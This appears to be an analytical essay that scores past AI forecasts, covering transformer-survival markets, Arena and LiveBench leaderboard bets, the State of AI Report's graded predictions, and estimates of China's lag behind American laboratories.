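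Two older forecasting questions were about whether architectures based on the transformer would still be state of the art (SOTA) at the end of 2025. The AI researcher Leo Gao wrote Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* Metaculus' *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* opened in July 2020, soon after OpenAI published GPT-3.

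| Question | Earlier chance for the transformer | Latest chance | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, January 2027 | 72% (October 2024), 90% (February 2025) | 98% (November 2026) | 20 |
| Manifold, the wager | 56% (August 2025) | 64% (April 2026) | 129 |
| Manifold, Gao's question | 68% (December 2024) | 97% (December 2025) | 70 |
| Metaculus, December 2025 | | 94% (weeks before closing) | 66 |

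The seven months between the latest figures explain only part of the gap, since Metaculus was already at 90% in February 2025, while Manifold stood at 56% that August. The wording doesn't explain the gap well either. The Metaculus question, written by will_aldred and elifland, is about "transformer models", which is narrower than Manifold's "Transformer-like" and should, if anything, produce a lower probability. Manifold's traders must also guess how Frankle and Rush would settle a dispute, but that risk seems too small to justify a price of 64%.

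Lack of interest is a better explanation. A trader who bought at 64% in April and was right would make a 56% profit by January. In a real-money market, that return would attract anyone who believed the Metaculus figure. Play money gives people less reason to trade, especially when other markets pay out sooner. Between August 2025 and April 2026, the price moved from 56% to 64% while total trading rose from about 23,000 units of play money to 25,000. Manifold offers new users 1,000 units, so two newcomers could have done about that much trading with their first allowance.

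Some trades had motives unrelated to transformers. Early on, one trader claimed "strong principled reasons" for keeping the price at 50% for a day, apparently because of a subsidy for the market. But another trader, selling a "No" position, argued that researchers would mostly stop looking for architectures and work on reinforcement learning instead. The news of 2025 supported that argument. Raschka, in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, calls DeepSeek's R1, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, "a really big deal".

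Small markets on related questions are no more consistent. Manifold's *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?* had six traders and stood at 15%. That implies an 85% chance that transformers stay dominant a year longer than the wager requires, though the question covers several fields, not only language. Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* had ten traders and put a "transformer-like" winner at 63% in October 2025. Manifold's *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture* gave a 27% chance of such an advance by the end of 2026. A significant fusion of a transformer with other components would qualify, so a "Yes" would not necessarily count against Frankle's side of the wager.

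The Metaculus forecast also has weaknesses. Only twenty people contributed, and the reasons displayed beside it are outdated and confused. In November 2026 the page still listed Google's PaLM and Nvidia's Megatron, both from before ChatGPT, as the leading models. It also listed two points against the transformer as factors in its favor: the quadratic cost of attention and the success of Eagle 7B, a model that doesn't use attention. The 98% figure is still the better estimate, mainly because so little time remains and no rival has appeared. The 72% forecast was much harder to make in October 2024, with more than two years to go.

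### The questions that have fallen due

Gao's question had the clearest rules. To count as a replacement, a model had to differ from transformers at least as much as transformers differ from recurrent networks. Anything still recognisable as a modified transformer counted as a transformer, and a result too close to call also counted in the transformer's favour. As far as outsiders could tell, the transformer had held its position when 2026 began, both by those rules and by those of the 2020 Metaculus question.

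The Brier score measures how far such forecasts were off. It adds up the squared differences between the probability given to each answer and what happened, so lower is better. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.5. Manifold's probability of 68% in December 2024 left 32% on the wrong answer, so it scores 0.32² + 0.32², or about 0.20. Its probability of 97% a year later scores about 0.002, but by then only two weeks remained.

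With hindsight, 68% looks too low. For the transformer to lose within a year, some company would have had to choose a very different design, train it at full scale and beat everyone else with it. One trader said they would be surprised if the laboratories risked a large training run on a new architecture. Rush, on the other side of the question, had feared that they wouldn't. The transformer didn't lose, but that single outcome can't prove that the forecast was badly judged, because things with a 68% chance happen about two times in three.

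### The Mamba winter of 2023

Expectations for state-space models rose quickly when Mamba appeared in December 2023. The newsletter Interconnects ran an article that month under a headline about whether language models needed attention at all. The next day it published *Interviewing Tri Dao and Michael Poli of Together AI* (2023), on the promise of state-space models in the language model market. The podcast The Cognitive Revolution released an emergency episode on Mamba and later interviewed its co-inventor in *The State Space Model Revolution, with Albert Gu*.

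These hopes came without dates or probabilities, so nobody can give them a Brier score. A year later, Latent Space (2024) described researchers as still looking for the next *Attention Is All You Need*, with candidates such as "retentive networks" and "subquadratic attention". By then, Nvidia's tests had shown that Mamba worked best when combined with a little attention. Alibaba and Moonshot later built large hybrids, while MiniMax tried one and then returned to full attention. As the enthusiasts expected, layers that keep a running summary reached some of the strongest open-weight models, but they had not completely replaced attention by the end of 2026.

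Mathematical arguments for replacing the transformer have fared similarly. In *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* (March 2026), Dubach cited a proof by Duman Keles and colleagues that computing attention must take quadratic time unless a basic conjecture in complexity theory is false. He also noted that the cache of a 70-billion-parameter model takes roughly 320 gigabytes at a million tokens. Both points are serious, but the proof applies to attention over all pairs of tokens and doesn't show that a good model must compute this in every layer. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, still a transformer, needs less than one gigabyte for its long-range cache at the same length. The two models differ in much more than their caches, so the comparison is inexact, but it shows how far developers can get around such a limit without abandoning the transformer.

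### The cost of not forecasting

In 2021, Lin Junyang refused to tell Alibaba's chip team whether transformers would last three more years, and as a result the company missed a chance to design a chip for transformers.

The team could justify building a specialised chip without being certain that transformers would survive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chip would earn 3 billion yuan if they did and lose 1 billion if they didn't. The project would be worth starting at any probability of survival above 25%, since 0.25 × 3 equals 0.75 × 1. Even a very doubtful expert might have given a higher figure. American export controls later made a good Chinese chip more valuable, so the benefit turned out to be larger than anyone could have calculated in 2021.

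Lin's caution was more reasonable than it looks in hindsight, because chip designers need a more detailed forecast than "still transformers". Between 2021 and 2024 developers turned to mixture of experts and much longer texts, which need more memory and faster connections between chips. A chip well suited to the transformers of 2021 might therefore have run those of 2024 poorly. The team would have needed to forecast the size of models, the length of texts and the share of parameters in use, as well as whether attention would survive, which was probably the easiest to predict.

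### Forecasts that named a source

The State of AI Report has graded 69 of its annual forecasts since 2018. The few about architecture mostly predicted that attention would spread to computer vision, to the internal models that game-playing agents learn, and to small hybrids with convolutional networks. The report graded all three as hits. The last grade is generous, because the report predicted that a hybrid would match the ImageNet record with a tenth of the parameters, and the model it credited fell slightly short of the record with about a fifth. The report did not name a successor to the transformer, or predict who would invent one, in any of the 69 forecasts.

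Altman bets that a much better architecture remains to be found, but he doesn't name an inventor either. Rush came closer in 2022 when he mentioned, almost in passing, Gu and a small academic laboratory. Gu co-wrote Mamba the following year. Gated DeltaNet, the direct ancestor of the linear attention in Kimi K3, began as an improvement on Mamba's second version. Rush will probably lose the wager, but he guessed fairly well where new ideas would come from.

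In June 2026 Andrew Curran, who comments on AI online, made a more specific prediction, that a team spun out of OpenAI would produce an architectural breakthrough in memory efficiency. A forecast that specifies both the kind of advance and the kind of source deserves a low probability even when both parts are plausible. If there were a 50% chance of such a breakthrough within a year, and a 10% chance that it would come from former OpenAI staff if it happened, the chance of both would be 5%.

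The first part has arguably come true, since DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, with its very small cache, about three months later. But DeepSeek has no such connection with OpenAI. Jerry Tworek's company, Core Automation, fits the second part. As of early December, neither it nor any other OpenAI spin-out appeared to have published a result that would fulfil the prediction.

### How much nine years can prove

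Betting on the transformer has won every time so far. These wins are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent wins would be, because they all concern the same architecture. If a replacement had taken over in 2024, Gao's question and the older Metaculus question would both have resolved the other way, and Frankle would probably be losing his bet too.

Frankle's appeal to history has the same problem. According to TubeGraph, which summarises podcasts, he argued in November 2024 that good architectures take about a generation to find, and that expecting something to blow the transformer away suddenly is "ahistorical". The LSTM was invented in 1997, 20 years before the transformer, but it had led language modelling for only about five years when the transformer replaced it. This one replacement therefore supports an estimate of either 20 years or five, depending on whether one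 counts from the LSTM's invention or from when it began to lead language modelling.

If the transformer faced a constant 1% chance of replacement each year, it would have had a 91% chance of surviving its first nine years. At 5% a year, that chance would have been 63%, and at 20%, 13%. Its survival therefore favours a 1% rate over a 20% rate by about seven to one, but is weak evidence for 1% over 5%. Over the next five years, those two lower rates imply a 5% and a 23% chance of replacement. The rate may also change, since AI could soon test far more designs than people ever did, while each year of investment in transformer hardware makes switching more expensive.

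## Forecasts of which laboratory or country would lead

Most forecasts that name a laboratory or country are about who will have the best-scoring model, which is only indirect evidence of who will invent the next architecture. As far as outsiders know, every company that has topped a general ranking since 2023 did so with a refined transformer. A forecaster could pick the top company correctly every month by judging release dates and training budgets well, without knowing who will replace the transformer. But these forecasts have dates and agreed outcomes, so they can be used to measure how well people judge the competition between laboratories.

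### Betting on the Arena leaderboard

Arena turns its users' votes into a score for each model. Polymarket and Kalshi, where people trade with real money, both run markets on who will be first on Arena's text leaderboard at a set time. A correct share pays $1, so a price of 36 cents implies a probability of 36%.

A week into January 2025, Polymarket's traders gave Google a 36% chance of leading at the end of that year, OpenAI 33%, xAI 12% and Anthropic 10%. Those prices appear in the description of a similar question on Manifold, *What organization will top the LLM leaderboards on LMArena* (2025), which adds that Google and OpenAI were then tied for first. Google won. Treating the remaining 9% as a single "other" outcome, the Brier score is:

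(1 − 0.36)² + 0.33² + 0.12² + 0.10² + 0.09² ≈ 0.55

A forecast that gave each of the five outcomes a 20% chance would have scored 0.80, and one that was certain of OpenAI would have scored 2, the worst possible result. The traders therefore did better than guessing, but they had given the two favourites nearly equal odds.

*Prediction markets* (Kubinec, 2025) describes how Kalshi's traders changed their forecasts of which laboratory would lead at the end of 2025. They favoured OpenAI when the market opened in November 2024. For two weeks in March 2025, around the release of Grok 3, they made xAI the favourite at 35%. Google's price then rose slowly and passed 91% after the release of Gemini 3. Traders also raised the chance of a Chinese model taking first place to more than 40% in response to DeepSeek's R1, but by late December it had fallen to about 2%.

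That month, Polymarket's traders gave Google a 74% chance of leading at the end of March 2026 and 65% at the end of June, but Google led on neither date. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026) lists Google first at the end of January and Anthropic first at the end of every month from February, when it took the lead with Claude Opus 4.6, to September. As yes-or-no forecasts about Google, the two prices score about 1.10 and 0.85, while a 50% forecast would have scored 0.5 each time.

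An early copy of Polymarket's *Which company has the best AI model end of March?* (2025) shows Google at 79%, xAI at 10.3%, OpenAI at 5.5% and Anthropic, the eventual winner, at 3.6%. Those odds have a Brier score of 1.57, about twice as bad as giving each company equal odds.

Traders did much better close to the deadline:

| Forecast made | Leader to predict | Winner | Chance given to the winner |
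|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | End of 2025 | Google | 36% |
| Winter 2025–26 | End of March 2026 | Anthropic | 3.6% |
| 24 March 2026 | End of March 2026 | Anthropic | 96.9% |
| 27 September 2026 | End of October 2026 | Google | 8% |
| 13 October 2026 | End of October 2026 | Google | 70% |

PredictMarketCap (2026) reported the figure for 24 March and called the result "a verdict" rather than a prediction. It guessed that the leading model was probably "Claude 3.5 Opus or its successor", a name almost two years out of date. A week before the deadline, traders can see the answer on the leaderboard without knowing much about the models.

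October was harder to forecast because the lead changed at short notice. *Best AI Model Odds* (Humphries, 2026) recorded an 8% chance for Google on 27 September. Sixteen days later, *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (商傳媒, 2026) reported 70% for Google, 23% for Anthropic and less than 1% for OpenAI. The most likely cause of Google's rise is its Gemini 4 Argon model, which also came close to the best models on other measures that month. A trader in late September had to guess when Google would release a model and how much users would like it.

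### The market for the end of 2026

Traders betting on which company will have the best AI model at the end of 2026 have favoured whichever company was ahead at the time. In January, when Google led, the wallet company Solflare displayed Kalshi prices of 51% for Gemini and 24% for Grok. By June, Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* had Anthropic at 67%, Google at 15%, OpenAI at 11% and xAI at 2.5%, although traders had put less than $12,000 into it. Humphries found Anthropic at 75% and OpenAI at 9% in late September.

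Google has led since October. On 24 November its Gemini 4 models held the top three places on the text leaderboard, with Gemini 4 Carbon first, and Google's chance of winning the month on Polymarket was 97%. The year-end question is open until noon in New York on 31 December.

If Google is still first on New Year's Eve, January's forecast will be the most accurate of the three. With the companies that have no listed price grouped as one outcome, January's prices would score 0.36, June's 1.19 and September's at least 1.28, where lower is better. January's traders would deserve only part of the credit, since they presumably didn't foresee that Anthropic would lead for eight months. If Anthropic retakes first place by New Year's Eve, June's score becomes 0.15 and September's about 0.1. When a market is settled by checking the leaderboard once a year, the result depends on who happened to release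 a model at the right time as well as who was generally ahead.

More money doesn't guarantee better information either. Shortly before the 2025 market closed, PolymarketScan's *Which company has best AI model end of 2025?* recorded $31 million of trades. The largest share, $8.7 million, was on whether Microsoft would win, which was priced at 0.1%. Google's contract attracted less than half as much. Much of the Microsoft trading probably came from people betting against the company for a tiny, nearly certain profit.

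### Rules that can pick the winner

The gaps at the top of Arena are often very small. A difference of d points between two models corresponds to this chance that a user prefers the higher-scoring one:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

On 24 November Carbon had 1,539 points and Argon 1,528. An 11-point gap implies that voters would prefer the higher-scoring model 51.6% of the time, and distinguishing that preference from chance would take nearly 4,000 direct votes between the two models. MUFG's *Global AI LM Rankings in July 2026* (2026) notes that the differences between first and tenth place are often not statistically significant.

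With gaps this small, the rule for ties can decide a bet. Under the Manifold question for 2025, tied companies would have been joint winners. Polymarket's rules for March 2026, reproduced in Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of March?*, gave a tie to the company first in alphabetical order, so Anthropic would have beaten Google or xAI, and Google would have beaten xAI. For December 2026, Polymarket compares unrounded scores first and uses alphabetical order only if those are also tied.

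Kalshi uses a different column of the leaderboard, Rank (UB), which ranks each model by how many others are clearly better after allowing for statistical error. Several models can therefore share first place. Kalshi breaks ties by higher score, then more votes, then earlier release. Arena has since given every model its own rank and shows the uncertainty separately, as a range of ranks the model could plausibly hold.

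Style matters too, because people tend to like long, neatly formatted answers. LMSYS (2024), the group that started Arena, introduced a version of the ranking that adjusts for an answer's length and its use of headings, bold text and lists. It adds the differences in style to the model of how people vote:

log-odds(A beats B) = a − b + γ · (style of A − style of B)

Here a and b are the two models' adjusted strengths, and γ measures how much users favour each style feature. Suppose model A wins 52% of votes against model B, but A's answers are longer, and users choose the longer of two equally good answers 54% of the time. Subtracting the effect of length leaves A with 48%, so B ranks higher.

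When LMSYS adjusted its scores for style on difficult prompts in 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to tie for first place with OpenAI's best model. Arena's default board also adjusted for style by August 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-5 debuted in first place. Polymarket's monthly questions use the unadjusted scores, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro won that month, so someone who had correctly predicted GPT-5's first-place debut could still have lost money.

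Another problem with Kalshi's monthly contracts is that each names a single model. In July, September and October 2026, a model that Kalshi hadn't listed came first, and every contract paid nothing. An unlisted company could likewise come first in Kalshi's market on LiveBench, a set of tests that is regularly rewritten so that models can't memorise the answers. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) describes the market on who will lead LiveBench's coding average at the end of 2026. In late August, Claude Fable 5 was first with 85.99 points, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol with 83.94. Traders gave Anthropic about a 60% chance of leading at the end of the year. A panel of eight experts gave Anthropic only 35% and OpenAI 36.7%, mainly because OpenAI had yet to release a specialised coding version of GPT-5.6. The panel also gave a 9.5% chance to a company without a contract. It considered more carefully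 than the traders what might change in four months, but neither forecast can be scored until 31 December.

Companies can also influence the scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documented developers testing several private versions of a model on Arena and publishing only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions each have a typical measurement error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average, which is more than the gap between first and third place on 24 November. First place on Arena is therefore a noisy measure of model quality and an even weaker basis for judging architecture.

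### The State of AI Report's scorecard

The State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich and colleagues, covers a much longer period than the markets. Of its 69 graded forecasts from 2018 to 2025, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses, for a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial ones. The forecasts don't include probabilities, so they have no Brier score. State of AI Report (2026) argues that 50% is the wrong comparison because most of the forecasts describe unusual events. That is reasonable, but without probabilities readers can't tell how unusual the team thought each event was.

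Ten forecasts name a laboratory, company or country as the source of a technical achievement:

| Made in | Forecast for the following year | Grade | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | A laboratory in China makes a significant research breakthrough | Hit | Chinese teams won a video-recognition contest and trained an image model in four minutes |
| 2018 | DeepMind has a breakthrough in playing StarCraft | Hit | AlphaStar beat a leading player 5–0 |
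| 2019 | Google has a breakthrough in quantum hardware that leads to at least five start-ups | Partial | The breakthrough came, with about four start-ups |
| 2020 | DeepMind makes a major advance beyond AlphaFold | Hit | AlphaFold 2 |
| 2020 | Facebook makes a breakthrough in augmented and virtual reality | Miss | Nothing major |
| 2021 | Anthropic becomes a "third pole" of AGI research | Miss | Not yet |
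| 2021 | DeepMind has a breakthrough in the physical sciences | Hit | Three papers on mathematics and materials |
| 2022 | DeepMind trains a far larger model that learns from several kinds of data by reinforcement | Miss | No published work |
| 2024 | Apple's research speeds up AI on personal devices | Miss | Apple's research did little to drive the trend |
| 2025 | A Chinese laboratory overtakes American ones on a major leaderboard | Hit | Kimi K3 led a web-development board |

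With half credit, these ten score 55%, about the same as the whole list. DeepMind accounts for three of the five hits, and none of the forecasts about Google, Facebook, Anthropic or Apple was a hit. Predicting that a productive laboratory will produce something again is fairly safe, particularly when "breakthrough" is undefined, and much easier than predicting that a specific newcomer will join it within a year.

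Most other forecasts about particular companies or countries concern business and politics. Forecasters correctly predicted that Nvidia would fail to buy the chip designer Arm and that regulators would examine Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. They wrongly predicted that the chip-equipment maker ASML would reach a market value of $500 billion within a year and that Chinese and American companies would spend $5 billion on European machine-learning firms.

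In 2021 the State of AI team expected Anthropic, then a new company, to publish work on the level of GPT or AlphaGo within a year. It didn't, but by 2026 many people considered it one of the two leading laboratories. Although the forecast got the timing wrong, it identified the right company, which arguably makes it more useful than some forecasts that came true.

In 2024, the State of AI Report team forecast that an open alternative would surpass OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tests. The forecast named no country, but DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, fulfilled it within about three months. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition against o1's 79.2%, and 49.2% on a software test against 48.9%. The competition had 30 problems, so the first margin is less than a fifth of a problem. The team deserves credit for a specific and difficult forecast, though "matched" would describe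 the result better than "surpassed". State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* counts the forecast among the team's hardest successes.

Both forecasts about China got generous grades. Winning a contest and training a known kind of model faster are real achievements, but few researchers would call either a significant breakthrough. The contest also took place in June 2018, the same month the forecast appeared, so the grade may rest partly on something that had already happened.

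### Did Kimi K3 take the lead?

The forecast in 2025 was that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American-dominated frontier "on a major leaderboard (e.g. LMArena/Artificial Analysis)". In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached first place on Arena's WebDev board, where users compare websites that models have built. The team graded the forecast as correct, but acknowledged that the lead was in one kind of task and did not amount to overall or sustained supremacy.

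The case for counting the forecast as correct depends on its wording. Arena runs the WebDev leaderboard, which many developers follow, and "a major leaderboard" doesn't have to mean the general one. The forecast also set no minimum length for the lead.

The case against it comes from the team's own explanation. State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*, written before the grading, says that the result should cover broad ability and survive routine updates. It adds that "a narrow subtask win does not clear the bar", and "narrow subtask win" describes K3's achievement quite accurately. K3 came third on Artificial Analysis's general index, one of the two examples in the forecast.

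"Partial" would be the fairer grade, because the team had published its interpretation in advance and people who relied on it would have expected a different verdict. With half credit for partial grades, the change would lower the score for the 2025 forecasts from 45% to 40% but leave the overall figure at about 57%.

The grade matters much more for anyone who bet on the forecast. Manifold's traders gave it about a 34% chance in autumn 2025, so they score a poor 0.87 if it came true and a good 0.23 if it didn't. Whether it came true depends on the definition of "major".

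### How far behind China was supposed to be

The usual way to measure China's lag is to count the days since an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current score. Raschka reported a lag of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December, which would mean that closed models had reached the same level by about 1 September. Raschka compared open-weight models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones, but the two gaps are nearly the same because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

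Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, told Bloomberg Television in May 2024 that America was probably two or three years ahead of China. In December he told ABC News that China had caught up remarkably in the previous six months. DeepSeek released R1 the following month, four months after OpenAI first showed o1. Epoch AI, the research group behind the capabilities index, calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and by 14 months at most. Schmidt's first estimate therefore exceeded even the widest gap in that record. He was right to lower it, but he overstated China's progress when he said it had caught up.

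In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expected American laboratories' unpublished algorithms to give them an advantage equivalent to having many times more computing power, and expected open-source developers to find it much harder to compete. He also warned that, because of poor security, the laboratories would "leak key AGI breakthroughs" to the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months.

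The prediction about open-source developers has done badly so far. Two and a half years later, the best open-weight models are about three months behind on general tests. Nobody can properly score the prediction about leaks, because a successful theft might never become public. The public cases involve chip designs, software and model outputs, not a stolen training method. Aschenbrenner thought stealing algorithms was the most likely way for China to stay competitive, but DeepSeek worked out and published its own recipe for reasoning models seven months after the essay. He seems to have underestimated how quickly a capable team can rediscover a method once it knows the method exists. Distillation also gave Chinese companies a way to narrow the gap without learning any algorithmic secrets.

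*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, was closer. In the scenario, the leading Chinese company, the fictional DeepCent, is about six months behind its fictional American rival in mid-2026. In April 2026 DeepSeek estimated that it was three to six months behind in reasoning, and Barry later estimated a gap of six to seven months in computer security. The scenario describes only one possible future, so one accurate number doesn't prove that its method was good. The scenario's American company also keeps its strongest models private for a time. If real laboratories do the same, the true gap is wider than comparisons of released models can show.

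In January 2026, Hassabis said that Chinese models might be "a matter of months" behind. This also fits the measurements, but almost any result would have fitted it. The phrase covers both a two-month gap and an eleven-month gap, which would have very different implications for policy.

| Claim | Made in | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt: two or three years | May 2024 | Too long |
| Aschenbrenner: open-source developers will struggle to compete | June 2024 | Wrong so far |
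| Aschenbrenner: key breakthroughs will leak within two years | June 2024 | Impossible to verify |
| *AI 2027*: about six months in mid-2026 | April 2025 | About right for released models |
| Hassabis: a matter of months | January 2026 | Right, but too vague to earn much credit |

Measures of the gap between America and China also disagree. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as quoted in the State of AI Report, concludes that the performance gap has effectively closed. But MUFG's *Global AI LM Rankings in April 2026* (2026) shows the highest-ranked Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM 5.1, in 14th place on Arena on 8 April.

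These findings are compatible, because the 13 models above Z.ai's came from just four companies, making Z.ai fifth by company, and the differences in score were small. The Index has also expressed the gap as a percentage of the Arena score. This is hard to interpret, because Arena could add 1,000 points to every score without changing any model's chance of winning, and the percentage would fall by almost half. The Index's 2025 edition gave a gap of 1.7% for February 2025, or roughly 24 points, so users preferred the American model about 53% of the time.

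A model can also be close to another in users' votes but several months behind it on harder tasks. Most people's prompts don't require a model's full ability, so two models can seem nearly equal in conversation while one is much better at finding a flaw in a computer network. On LiveBench's coding average in August, Kimi K3 was ninth, about four and a half points behind Claude Fable 5. The lag in months is the most useful of these measures for forecasting, as long as the forecaster names the test.

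### Google, OpenAI and the missing moat

In May 2023 the newsletter SemiAnalysis published a leaked memo by Luke Sernau, an engineer at Google. He wrote, "We aren't positioned to win this arms race and neither is OpenAI". He expected both to lose to open-source developers, because neither had a "moat", a lasting advantage that competitors couldn't copy.

Sernau had good reasons for thinking so. Meta's Llama model had leaked two months earlier, and outsiders were improving it within days. A technique called low-rank adaptation let students and hobbyists adapt a model for a few hundred dollars. They left a table of weights W fixed and trained only a small correction BA, the product of two narrow tables, which was added to W. For a 4,096-by-4,096 table and a correction of rank 8, this means training about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

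The memo's weakest evidence was a chart that put Vicuna, one of these adapted models, at 92% of ChatGPT's quality and Google's Bard at 93%. The scores came from GPT-4, which judged the answers to 80 questions. Vicuna was trained on conversations with ChatGPT, so its answers sounded a lot like ChatGPT's, and a short test of this kind could easily miss how much less knowledge it had.

Three and a half years later, Google has the top model on Arena, OpenAI has some of the strongest models, and both keep the weights of their best models private. Sernau was right that rivals would reproduce most advances within months, but wrong about who those rivals would be. The best open-weight models come from companies with large budgets, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, over 200 times as many as the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna in the memo's chart. A company without lasting secrets can still stay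 ahead if it can pay for its next training run before competitors finish copying the last one.

Others thought that only Google was in trouble. In December 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared, Gmail's creator, Paul Buchheit, wrote that Google "may be only a year or two away from total disruption". This was a warning rather than a firm prediction. He expected AI answers to replace the page of search results from which Google earns most of its money. AI answers have since taken over part of that page, but Google supplied many of them itself. Two years after his warning, its annual revenue from search and related services had risen from $162 billion to $198 billion.

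The broader view that Google had missed its chance lasted until about 2025. It was based on real failures, including a mistake in Bard's first advertisement and Google's slowness to release a chatbot. Pessimists paid less attention to Google's own chips, revenue and researchers, which a bad product launch doesn't destroy. By December 2025, traders thought it very likely that Google would still be first the following March.

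At an event in Delhi in June 2023, the investor Rajan Anandan asked Sam Altman whether three Indian engineers with $10 million could build something like OpenAI's models. Altman replied that "it's totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models", but added that they should try anyway. DeepSeek started work that summer and matched OpenAI's o1 a year and a half later.

Strictly speaking, Altman wasn't wrong, because the question was about a team with $10 million, and no group with that total budget has built a frontier model from scratch. Many people have cited DeepSeek as a counterexample, but its often-quoted figure of $5.6 million covers only the final training run of V3, at an assumed rental price. It excludes salaries, failed experiments and earlier models. The broader claim that others couldn't catch OpenAI proved false within two years.

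### What the errors share

The most common error is to assume that the current leader will stay in front. DeFi Rate's list of 15 monthly winners, from August 2025 to October 2026, allows a rough test of this habit:

| Rule | Correct |
|---|---|
| The leader will be the same one month later | 12 of 14 |
| The leader will be the same three months later | 8 of 12 |
| The leader will be the same six months later | 2 of 9 |

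The lead changed only twice in that period, so the exact numbers mean little, but they may help explain why traders did well a week ahead and so badly three to six months ahead. MUFG notes that OpenAI dominated the ranking for more than a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in March 2024, and that the order has changed dozens of times in three years. Traders could have consulted that history in December 2025, when they gave Google a 65% chance of leading the following June. Forecasters who focused on single companies made the same mistake with Google, judging its position from its latest product.

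A forecaster could instead start from how often the lead changes. If a leader has a 14% chance of losing first place each month, as in DeFi Rate's list, it has a 63% chance of keeping it for three months and about a 40% chance for six. The forecaster should then adjust those figures up or down for news about coming releases. New architectures have no comparable rate, because there is only one past replacement to estimate it from.

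Vague terms caused many of the other problems. People could agree with a forecast that used "breakthrough", "months", "major leaderboard" or "moat" while expecting different events. Hassabis could have made his remark testable by giving a range with a probability, such as an 80% chance that the best Chinese model was between three and nine months behind on a named test.

Self-grading also makes forecasters' records harder to judge, even when the grading is honest. The State of AI team publishes a reason for every grade, so outsiders can tell that the Kimi K3 verdict is doubtful. It has also been strict at times, as when it marked down its forecast about Anthropic. Most forecasters do much less. Pundits choose which of their old remarks to repeat, which makes their records look better than they are. Newspapers have the opposite effect, because they are more likely to revisit a spectacular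 failure, such as the Google memo, than a dull estimate that was roughly correct.

Lin Junyang gave a 20% chance that a Chinese company will be the world's leading AI company, a forecast that can't be judged until between 2029 and 2031. It is more specific than most forecasts about China because it has a probability and a date. But neither Lin nor the moderator said which ranking would decide the outcome, and judging by Arena's rankings, the answer could depend on the month when it is checked.
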